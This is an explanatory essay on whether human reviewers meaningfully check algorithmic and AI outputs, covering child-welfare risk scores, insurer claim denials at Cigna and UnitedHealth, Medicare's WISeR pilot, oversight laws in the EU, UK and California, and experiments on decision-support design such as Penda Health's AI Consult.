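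Discretion can also make disparities worse. In selective adherence, people follow advice that fits what they already believe about a group and reject advice that doesn't. Cheng and Chouldechova cite research on bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode a recommendation against cash bail more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white ones. Judges in whiter counties also followed the tool's lenient advice more readily. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study in which Maryland judges in violent cases tended to accept recommended sentences that were mistakenly too light and discount those that were mistakenly too heavy. The child-protection workers did the opposite, mostly correcting scores that were too low.

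### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, tested whether a risk-scoring tool improves children's lives. In a large Colorado county, teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which referrals to investigate. Between November 2020 and March 2022, the researchers randomly chose which households' scores the teams could see at the meeting. The trial covered 4,681 children. The score predicted removal from home within two years. A score of 15 meant a 14% chance of removal, and a score of 20 meant 48%. Workers didn't have to consult the score, but their notes record it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

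The researchers then followed the children through hospital records, which the tool had not used. Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries, or about 34 fewer for every 1,000 children, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.068). A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The researchers had registered the six outcomes before the trial, but not the index. Other ways of combining the outcomes gave similar results. In another analysis they had not registered, the share of children with extremely high harm fell from 1.5% to about 0.6%.

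The teams achieved this without investigating more families. At every score level, teams that had the scores investigated nearly the same share of families as teams that did not, but they chose different families. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited when the team had a score, compared with 6% when it did not. Children also came to less harm after being screened out by a team with a score than by a team without one, although this difference was only marginally significant.

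Grimon and Mills think the score summarised a family's history quickly, which left the team more time to discuss the new allegation. The meeting notes modestly support this. When teams had a score, they were about four percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and to use words that distinguish past from present, such as "prior" and "new". The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty. The trial can't rule out that any number on the screen would have prompted a more careful discussion.

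Gaps in harm between disadvantaged children and others appeared to shrink by 50% to 80% with the tool, but the estimates are so imprecise that the gaps may not have changed. The most striking change in investigations was for Black children with below-median scores. Without the tool, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate them than other children with similar scores. With it, the rates were about equal. The size of this change is very uncertain because the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in the comparison had as few as 23 children.

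The trial simulated full automation, because state law would not have allowed the tool to decide alone. The researchers took the group whose teams were not shown scores, ranked the children by score, and assumed the tool would have selected the top 30% for investigation, the same share as the teams. Where the teams and the tool agreed, the researchers used the child's actual hospital record. Where only the teams had chosen to investigate, the researchers assumed the child would have been no worse off without a visit, which favours the tool. For children whom only the tool would have selected, they tried a range of possible benefits from investigation.

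According to the abstract, workers with the tool would outperform automation, but the difference in harm was not statistically significant. The result is still some evidence in favour of workers with the tool, because the assumptions favoured automation. However, the automated rule was a weak comparison because it ignored the reason for the call, and a system that could read the allegation might do better. The evidence on equity is stronger, because relying on the tool alone would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers investigated without it, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm.

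### What workers said about the scores

Eiermann, Wildeman and colleagues obtained recordings of 41 meetings in Douglas County, also in Colorado, covering 207 referrals. Only some teams could see a score. These teams discussed the family first, formed a view and then opened the tool, sometimes after guessing the score.

The researchers never saw a team question a score that matched its decision. When a score differed from the team's view, the team usually looked for faults in the tool. Workers said that it gave too much weight to old reports, or that it didn't account for a counsellor already helping the parents. One team screened out a child with a score of 19 because the concerns were "from the past" and the agency had already investigated them. These may be good reasons, but people who look for faults only in advice they disagree with will find them whether or not the advice is right.

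Middling scores frustrated the teams. One worker said of a score of 12, "I don't know what that means." For each score, the screen also showed the percentage of children whom the agency would probably remove from home, which was under 5% for scores below 9 and 35% for a score of 20. The workers discussed only the scores, but the percentages would have shown them that even most children with the highest score would stay at home.

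A high score changed the decision in only two cases. In one, a score of 16 led a team to reconsider a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. In the other, a score of 20 led a worker to alert colleagues who already had an open case on the child. Across the referrals, the researchers found no significant association between scores and decisions. The tool could still be useful, because Grimon and Mills also found almost no relationship between scores and investigations in a trial where children seem to have benefited.

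### Why these workers defer less than clinicians in tests

The main reason is probably that hotline workers have independent information. In the experiments on automation bias, the clinician and the software usually worked from the same scan or written case, so a clinician who disagreed had only her own reading of that evidence to rely on. A hotline worker has heard an allegation that the model may not have used. When she overrules a score of 19 because the child is already in custody, she is using a fact that the score leaves out. The Allegheny fault fits this explanation, since workers did best when the missing facts were available elsewhere.

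Forming a view before seeing the score may help, but it isn't enough on its own. The dermatology physicians who gave their own answers first still abandoned many correct ones when the software disagreed. Accounts of the Allegheny procedure differ on whether screeners make their recommendation before or after seeing the score.

Group discussion may also help explain why workers correct wrong scores. A colleague may know the family, and a worker who wants to follow a score has to persuade the others. In the Colorado trial, the tool appeared to reduce some disparities more in larger teams, but the trial did not randomize team size, and the researchers could not show that larger teams prevented more harm. Workers in Allegheny also corrected wrong scores, and the formal process there involves one screener and one supervisor, though colleagues often consult each other informally.

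The workers were sceptical of the tools, but Eiermann and colleagues found no evidence that they resisted them on principle, and Allegheny's decisions moved closer to the scores after the tool was introduced. Doubting a particular score can protect a family from a bad prediction, but a general distrust would lead workers to ignore accurate ones too. Many workers in Allegheny also thought that receiving benefits raised a family's score, but county documentation says that for 45% of families, receiving benefits was associated with a lower score than similar families had.

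Some of the contrast comes from how researchers measure deference. In the clinical experiments, they plant a definite wrong answer and count how many people adopt it. A risk score estimates a child's risk of foster care, so a worker can accept that the risk is high and still decide that this report doesn't justify a visit. Most of the wrong scores in Allegheny were also close to the correct ones, and a 12 in place of a 13 would mislead hardly anyone. A fairer comparison would give workers the same referrals with and without a large planted error, as the clinical studies do. The mandatory label comes closest to a definite recommendation, and workers followed it in more than half of the cases where it was wrong, although some of those families may have needed a visit anyway.

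### When an override discards a good prediction

Workers who are free to reject bad scores can also reject good ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge a long line of research in which statistical models predict better than experts, even when the experts see the model's prediction and improve because of it. A worker remembers the family she rightly left alone despite a score of 19, but may never hear about the child she wrongly left alone, because an agency learns little about families it doesn't visit.

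In the Colorado trial, teams screened out some children with a score of 20 without seeing the score. Later harm among these children was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. A rule requiring a visit to every child with that score might have identified some of those at risk. Supporters of mandatory thresholds can fairly cite this group, since the scores were available in principle and the teams' own judgement had not been enough.

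The same comparison weakens the case for such a rule once workers have the tool. When teams could see the score, screened-out children who scored 20 had later harm only about 0.1 standard deviations above average. The difference between the two groups narrowly missed conventional significance (p = 0.070) and is based on a small part of the sample. If it is real, workers who were free to ignore the score had already found most of the children whom a compulsory rule would have caught. The rule would then mostly add visits to families that the teams had good reason to leave alone. Of the children with the highest scores, 30% had been investigated in the previous year.

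A high score predicts trouble, but an investigation is worthwhile only if it changes what happens next. Another visit may not help a family with a very high score that the agency saw last month, and a family with a low score and no record may need help today. The strongest argument for discretion is that workers can tell these families apart, and the Colorado trial is the best evidence that they sometimes do. The trial covered one county and one tool, and compared workers who had a score with workers who had none. No trial has yet compared workers who can override a score with workers who must follow it.

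## Reviewers who approve without examining the case

Reviewers who lack the independent information and authority that Allegheny County's hotline workers had tend to approve the system's output without examining the case. All the system's errors then go uncorrected, even though every decision has a person's name on it.

### How review becomes nominal

The simplest cause is lack of time. Suppose an insurer gives one reviewer 400 outputs to approve in a seven-hour day:

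7 × 3,600 seconds ÷ 400 = 63 seconds each

In that time she has to open the file, read it, decide and record the decision. If a proper check takes five minutes, she can check 84 outputs a day, but only by approving the other 316 unread. Suppose she picks the 84 at random and catches 80% of the errors in them. She would then catch about 17% of the errors across all 400 outputs, or three or four errors if 20 outputs are wrong. The insurer would need almost five reviewers to check every output properly.

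Overriding usually takes more work than accepting. A reviewer can accept with one click, but an override may require written reasons and a supervisor's agreement. If that takes ten minutes, one override uses up the time for nine or ten other cases. An agency needs written reasons to audit overrides, but requiring them still discourages her from disagreeing. She also has more to fear from overriding, because she alone is responsible if she replaces a correct output, but she can blame the system if she accepts a wrong one.

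Some managers also set targets for agreement. Under a 95% target, a reviewer who checks 400 outputs can override only 20. If 40 are wrong, she has to approve 20 of them even if she finds them all. The agreement rate then can't show that the system is accurate, because staff would reach 95% whether it was or not.

More time doesn't help a reviewer who sees only the output, because she has nothing to check it against. It also doesn't help a reviewer who has no authority to change the result, like the assessors in Australia's home-care programme.

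### Batch denials at Cigna

The American insurer Cigna uses a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". For certain tests and treatments, Cigna keeps a list of the diagnoses it will cover. If a doctor bills for one of these with a diagnosis that isn't on the list, the system flags the claim, and a medical director, a doctor on Cigna's staff, signs the denial.

ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files. It relied on internal documents and interviews with former employees, one of whom said that 50 denials took ten seconds. According to the documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

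At that speed, 300,000 denials take doctors 100 hours in total. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for about 85 doctors. A monthly scorecard listed 121,000 denials for one medical director in the first two months of the year. Even if she had done nothing else for 42 seven-hour days, she would have had less than nine seconds for each.

ProPublica's figures for one test also suggest why Cigna did not pay for longer reviews. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It expected to deny about 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, and to save roughly US$2.4 million, or about US$135 a claim. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, reviewed by a nurse and a medical director, could cost a few hundred dollars. At US$200 each, the reviews would have cost about US$3.6 million, more than the denials would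 have saved.

Reading the file would not have guaranteed the right decision. Cigna refused to pay US$350 for a vitamin D test that Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had needed because of bone pain. When he appealed, a different Cigna doctor upheld the denial on the grounds that he had no previously documented deficiency, although his own doctor had used the test to find one. An independent reviewer then read his medical record and decided that the test had been necessary.

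Cigna disputes this account, telling ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that it was incorrect to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a simple way to speed up payment for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. The company points out that the review happens after treatment, so it doesn't prevent anyone from getting care, although the patient may still have to pay the bill. InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials* reports the company's statement that AI does not power the process. That may well be true, since matching codes against a list takes only a fixed rule, but a doctor can approve a fixed rule's results just as easily without reading the claims. ProPublica could not establish how many claims PxDx approved, so the 300,000 denials can't be turned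 into a denial rate, let alone an error rate.

Patients sued Cigna in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California in July 2023. In its March 2025 *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the court decided which of their claims could go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and considers whether the alleged conduct would break the law, so the order is not a finding that Cigna did what the patients allege.

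The patients said Cigna's policies promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna answered that its doctors did decide, because they were the ones using the system. Judge Dale Drozd rejected this argument, holding that the promise could not mean that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that, on the facts alleged, doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm.

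Other parts of the order favored Cigna. The company produced evidence that PxDx had not processed the insurance claims of three of the six patients, including the lead plaintiff. Those three had no evidence to the contrary, so Drozd dismissed their claims about the use of PxDx. He also dismissed all six patients' claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment, but he allowed them to try again.

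In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that its decisions on the patients' claims had violated ERISA, the federal law on employee benefit plans. On 30 October 2026, the plaintiffs asked to represent a class of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). Under the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), Cigna has until January 2027 to oppose the request. An earlier order set the trial for November 2027.

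### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth concerns pressure to agree with a prediction. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, which handled half of the nursing-facility requests in the inspector general's study, developed a tool called nH Predict. The tool estimates how many days of rehabilitation a patient will need by comparing her with about six million earlier patients, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle, had about 19 days of rehabilitation before UnitedHealth stopped paying. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

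The families who sued in November 2023 allege that the company let the tool override doctors' judgement and knew that it had a 90% error rate. That percentage is the share of appealed denials that the insurer reversed, so it doesn't measure how often the tool was wrong.

The reported targets for staff are better evidence of nominal review. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the health news site STAT found internal documents in which managers told clinical employees to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the tool's projection. HEALTH CARE un-covered adds that staff who missed the target risked discipline. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to an employee's average instead of to each patient, the employee could keep one patient longer only by sending others home sooner.

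The company says the tool is a guide for planning care and that it does not use it to make coverage decisions. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025) reports the company's position that only medical directors make those decisions, using Medicare's criteria. This could be true even if the plaintiffs are right about the pressure on staff, because a medical director might sign every denial while the employees who prepared the cases worked towards the tool's projected date. It would help to know how often directors approved a longer stay than the tool projected.

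No court has yet decided whether nH Predict determined patients' coverage. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal law blocked most of the claims, but he let two contract claims continue because he could resolve them by reading the insurance documents. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records, granting six of the plaintiffs' seven categories of request at least in part, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The records include internal documents on whether the company designed the tool to override doctors' clinical judgement, Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* reports. By August the company was trying to add a new defence, and the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows that the motions to certify a class were still to come. Humana,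 another large insurer that used the tool, faces a similar suit.

In both cases, much depends on what the insurer promised its customers about who would decide. Such promises are a weak basis for a general duty to review cases carefully, because an insurer could promise less. The patients suing Cigna also rely on a California statute, which an insurer cannot avoid by rewriting its policies.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

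Traditional Medicare, which the US government runs itself, rarely required prior authorisation until January 2026, when the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) began a six-year pilot in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), covers 13 kinds of treatment that CMS considers prone to fraud or misuse, such as steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes. Six private companies use AI to review requests. A doctor can treat a patient without asking first, but the company will review the claim before Medicare pays.

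A contractor in the WISeR pilot must get a second opinion from a licensed clinician before it issues a denial based on AI, according to National Law Review's *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026). Cohere Health, the contractor in Texas, says its technology automates approvals but never denies care. If so, clinicians can spend all their time on the requests that might end in refusal. But they know that the software has declined to approve each of these requests, which may push them towards refusing.

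CMS pays the contractors a percentage of the savings from care they avert. Suppose a contractor keeps 10% of the cost of a US$3,000 procedure. It earns US$300 if its clinician confirms the refusal, and nothing if she spends another 20 minutes on the file and finds that the patient qualifies. HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews* (2026) reports that CMS will also penalise contractors for inappropriate decisions or high appeal rates. The penalty for appeals is weak if few patients appeal, and the penalty for inappropriate decisions works only if someone independent checks the refusals.

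Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett measured the pilot's early effect by comparing changes in the six states with changes in the rest of the country between 2024 and June 2026, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Relative to the other states, steroid injections for back pain fell by 15.0% and the other targeted services by 19.5%. Services that did not need authorisation did not change significantly, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. This makes it more likely that the pilot caused the fall.

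But the study can't show whether patients lost wasteful care or care they needed, as Neprash herself said. The fall reflects refusals, but also patients still waiting for an answer and doctors who stopped asking. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* reports that federal and company officials in Texas estimated that 62% of requests succeeded at the first attempt, but some of the others may have lacked only a document. None of these figures shows how long clinicians spend on a refusal or how often they disagree with the software.

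The evidence of administrative trouble is clearer. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* reports that Bill Curry, a 65-year-old Oklahoman, spent ten hours on the road for one injection because he learned only at the clinic that he needed approval. Records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained after suing CMS show that in the pilot's first three months the agency asked at least four of the six contractors for explanations or plans to correct problems. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program* reports that CMS later ordered Virtix Health, the contractor in Washington state, to produce such a plan because it was reviewing requests too slowly. Abe Sutton, the official in charge of the pilot, said it aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care.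 A House committee voted in June to stop funding the pilot, but it was still running in November.

Contractors under pressure to answer faster can either hire more clinicians or give each one less time per case. A deadline without a minimum standard of review makes the second option attractive because it is cheaper.

### What the law requires of a reviewer

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that other laws authorise. Because it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an agency might escape it by having an employee click "approve" without examining the case. European data protection authorities addressed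 this in 2018 guidelines, saying that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA scored her, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that the score is an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a care agency could not avoid Article 22 by having staff sign whatever a risk score implied. The court set no numerical threshold for "strongly", and a score that staff regularly overrule, as in Allegheny County, might fall outside the ruling.

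Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, disregard or reverse their output, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article explicitly names. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. High-risk uses include decisions on public benefits and health services, and risk assessment and pricing in health insurance.

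The trial with AI-trained physicians in Pakistan suggests that awareness of automation bias does not remove it. The Act also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so it probably wouldn't cover a calculation like Robodebt's averaging. The high-risk duties do not apply yet, because an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and insurance, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

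In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Under that wording, a doctor who clicks through 50 denials does not appear to be meaningfully involved. But the Act does not define "meaningful". It only requires organisations to consider how far a decision relies on profiling, and it lets ministers specify in regulations what counts. It also allows solely automated decisions more widely than the old law did, provided that people can contest them and get a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use health data, so an agency that assesses care needs has more reason than most to claim that its staff are meaningfully involved.

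California's rule comes closest to describing what a reviewer must do. State law already allowed only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to refuse care as medically unnecessary. The patients suing Cigna rely on that statute. SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars algorithms and other software tools from making such refusals and requires the professional to consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. It covers simple rule-based software as well as AI. It does not apply to most Medicare Advantage decisions or to employers that fund their own health plans, because federal law governs those.

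| Law | Authority to change the result | Enough time | Competence | Measured catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Only in guidelines | No | Only in guidelines | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Not stated; requires "support" | Yes | No |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | No |
| California SB 1120 | Yes | Not stated; requires study of the case | Yes | No |

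None of the four sets a minimum time for each review or requires an organisation to measure what share of wrong outputs its reviewers catch. SB 1120 requires insurers to review the tool's performance periodically, but that review covers the system's errors, not the reviewer's. An insurer could employ qualified doctors, give them full authority and train them on automation bias, and still send each of them 400 cases a day. Under SB 1120, a patient would then have to prove that the reviewing doctor had not considered her history, and the insurer holds the records that could show this.

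### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that better-drafted policies won't solve the problem. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for some form of human oversight. He concluded that they rely on an ability people mostly lack, because in experiments and in practice people often miss a system's errors and override it in the wrong cases.

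If that is right, the policies are worse than useless, because they let an agency defend a faulty algorithm it could not otherwise defend by pointing to the person who checks it. Nobody then has to ask whether the algorithm is good enough to use, and when it harms someone, the blame can fall on a front-line employee who had little chance of preventing the harm. The English carers who were reassured by the mere mention of a social worker's check illustrate the risk.

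Green therefore wants the agency to carry the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one for that decision and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case. Agencies could still rely on human review, but only if someone had tested it.

Catching errors is only part of a reviewer's job. A client who has lost her care can ask a named reviewer for reasons, and a court can question that person, but neither can hold an algorithm accountable. A reviewer can also act on facts that the system leaves out, as the Allegheny caseworker did with the child who was already in custody. Even a reviewer who misses many errors may be the client's only chance to have such a fact considered before the decision takes effect.

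This is a good argument for keeping people in these decisions, but an agency whose review is nominal can't rely on it. A doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on a claim cannot explain why she denied it, and she never saw the facts that might have changed her mind. Holding her responsible would also be unfair if her employer set the pace.

Green's argument is weaker where he generalises about what people can do. The contrast between clinicians in tests and hotline workers suggests that what reviewers can do depends heavily on the conditions of review, which an agency controls. This is a reason to accept his demand for evidence, because a catch rate measured in one workplace may not hold in another where reviewers have less time or see less of the file.

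## Checks at the moment of decision

An agency that has to show its oversight works, as Green demands, can draw on experiments that test different ways of organising the check. Researchers have varied when practitioners see the output, what it shows them, who checks whom, how many people review a case and which cases reach a person.

### People with AI against the better of the two

The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of more than 100 experiments, most of which used older kinds of AI. It reports results as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The combination outperformed both when people were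 better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

In October 2026 the same researchers published an update on generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). It covered 420 papers and found the same pattern, with people and AI together showing a gain of 0.53 over people alone and a loss of 0.35 against the better of people alone or AI alone. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments test the AI by itself. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The papers come from every field, so the averages don't describe clinicians in particular.

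For physicians the gain looks smaller. Feuerriegel's *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* reports a gain of 0.20 over physicians alone, from 15 studies with 498 physicians. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) included ten studies, but only two could be pooled for scores on diagnosis and treatment. In those two, physicians scored about five points higher with a language model. The researchers calculated that the true effect in a new setting could lie between 32 points lower and 41 points higher, so it is unknown whether a model would help there. They found no overall difference in time. In a rheumatology trial, however, a language model certified in the EU made physicians faster but no more accurate, according to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026).

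An AI system working alone can score much higher than physicians who use it. In *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 250 Chinese physicians wrote treatment plans for difficult cases. Each plan received a score from 0 to 100, based on an expert panel's list of what a good plan for that case should contain. Physicians averaged 53 alone, 61 with a reference tool and 66 with the AI system. The system's own plans scored 19 points higher than the plans physicians wrote with its help for the same cases. Employees of the system's developer took part in the study, and plans earned points for each listed item they mentioned, including items a physician might think too obvious to write down.

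The relevant comparison depends on what the agency is allowed to do. If the law requires a practitioner to decide, the comparison is between her decisions with and without the tool, and on average the tool improves them. If the agency could let the system decide alone, or could do without it, the comparison is between the practitioner using the tool and whichever of the two performs better alone.

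### Deciding before seeing the output

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick acceptance and makes a person think. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve this purpose (*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, 2026). Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested such steps with AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Volunteers looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. Some had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked.

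These steps reduced the volunteers' reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did. But people liked the most effective designs least, and the benefit went mainly to those who enjoy effortful thinking, so reviewers inclined to click through may gain little. A later experiment in *AI Watchdog* (2026) supports this worry. When 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three forcing functions failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, and those who disliked effortful thinking did particularly badly.

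Forcing functions can also do harm if they make people more likely to stick to their own answers even when the system is right. Suppose a system gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. A reviewer who sees its answer first corrects 30 of the errors and wrongly changes 1% of the 900 correct outputs, so 79 decisions end up wrong. If she has to commit to her own answer first, she may correct 50 errors but also keep her own wrong answer in 4% of the cases the system got right. That adds 36 errors to the 50 she misses, for a total of 86. Her clients are slightly worse off, with seven more wrong decisions, even though her catch rate has risen from 30% to 50%.

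*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders directly. Seventy American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to act as a colleague. In the first-opinion group, physicians saw the AI's analysis and then wrote their own. In the second-opinion group, they wrote their answers using ordinary reference works, pasted those answers into the system and then decided whether to revise them. In both groups, the system could show where the two analyses agreed and disagreed.

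| | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary references | 75% | Not reported |
| AI as second opinion | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI as first opinion | 85% | 631 seconds |
| AI alone | 87% | Not applicable |

The differences in overall score and time taken between the two orders could be due to chance. But physicians who saw the AI first scored about 9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient most, and that difference was statistically significant. (The abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, which seems to be the median.)

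This does not necessarily contradict the case for deciding first, because the AI was more accurate than the physicians, so those who relied on it more would be expected to score higher. The researchers did not plant errors in the AI's answers, so the trial does not measure how often physicians catch them. It does show that seeing the AI's view can still make some decisions worse when people decide first. In the second-opinion group, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the physician saw the AI's view and fell in 12.

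Those two counts exist only because the physicians had recorded an answer beforehand. An agency that sees only the final decision can't tell whether the practitioner agreed with the system or deferred to it. Even if deciding first doesn't improve accuracy, a sample of recorded first answers would show how often practitioners abandon correct ones.

The order of opinions also affected the AI, even though the researchers had told it to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 3% of cases when the AI went first, and in 48% when it had already received the physician's answers. Because a second opinion produced this way partly repeats the first, the software should complete its analysis before it receives the physician's answer, and show it after the physician has answered.

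### Showing uncertainty and reasons

A system can show the practitioner how likely each output is to be correct. Suppose it gives half of its outputs a 95% chance of being correct and the other half a 60% chance, and these figures are accurate. A practitioner who is right 75% of the time in both halves should follow the system on the first half and use her own judgement on the second. She would then be right in 85% of cases, compared with 77.5% if she always followed the system and 75% if she ignored it.

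This gain depends on two conditions. First, the stated certainty has to be calibrated, meaning that outputs marked 95% are right about 95% of the time. If they are right only 70% of the time, she will follow the system in cases where her own judgement is better. Second, she has to be good at the cases that the system finds hard. If she is right in only 60% of those, her overall accuracy falls back to 77.5%, the same as if she had always followed the system. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy report an example of this second problem in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020). Their volunteers predicted people's incomes with an AI's help. Confidence scores helped them learn when to trust the AI, but their decisions did not become more accurate, because they had too little knowledge that the AI lacked.

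*AI Watchdog* describes five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers only if checking the explanation took less effort than solving the problem. A warning that a dose is too high for a patient's kidneys meets that condition if the blood result is shown beside it. A paragraph on why an older man needs 12 hours of care a week doesn't, because the assessor would have to assess him again to check it.

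Otherwise a reason may simply make the output more persuasive. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians agree more often with the diagnoses they saw, although the explanations contained errors. The misleading citations in the dermatology experiment had a similar effect.

*AutoAnalysis* found that people gained more from AI that explained itself, which appears to conflict with this, but the two findings are compatible. If a system is right in 90% of cases, anything that makes people accept more of its answers will tend to raise their average score, even if they catch fewer of its mistakes. The larger gains may also have another cause, because the experiments with explanations differed from the others in many ways. An agency that tests explanations should therefore measure how people respond to wrong outputs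 separately from right ones. Asking practitioners how confident they feel is no substitute, because nearly all the physicians in Everett and colleagues' study said the AI's recommendations made them more confident in their diagnoses, including some whose answers had got worse.

### Penda Health: the clinician decides and the system raises alarms

Penda Health runs primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then do a supervised year, see most of the patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, reverses the usual roles by having a language model, GPT-4o, check the clinical officer's work. The officer examines the patient and types her notes, and the model checks them for mistakes whenever she leaves an important field, such as the diagnosis or the prescription. A green tick means the model has found no concern, and a yellow bell marks advice she may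 ignore. A red pop-up is a serious warning she must acknowledge before going on, though she can still leave her decision unchanged.

Much of Penda's work went into the timing and number of the alarms. In an earlier version, clinicians had to press a button to get feedback, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda then tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Early tests also produced too many red warnings about gaps in the patient's history, so Penda raised the threshold for those but kept the red warnings for missing vital signs.

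*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda had randomly given half of its clinicians access to the tool. Physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each came from. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% with it and 57% without it.

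OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and helped write it. The physicians rated only the patients' records, so a clinician who gave the same care but documented it better could appear to make fewer errors. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error.

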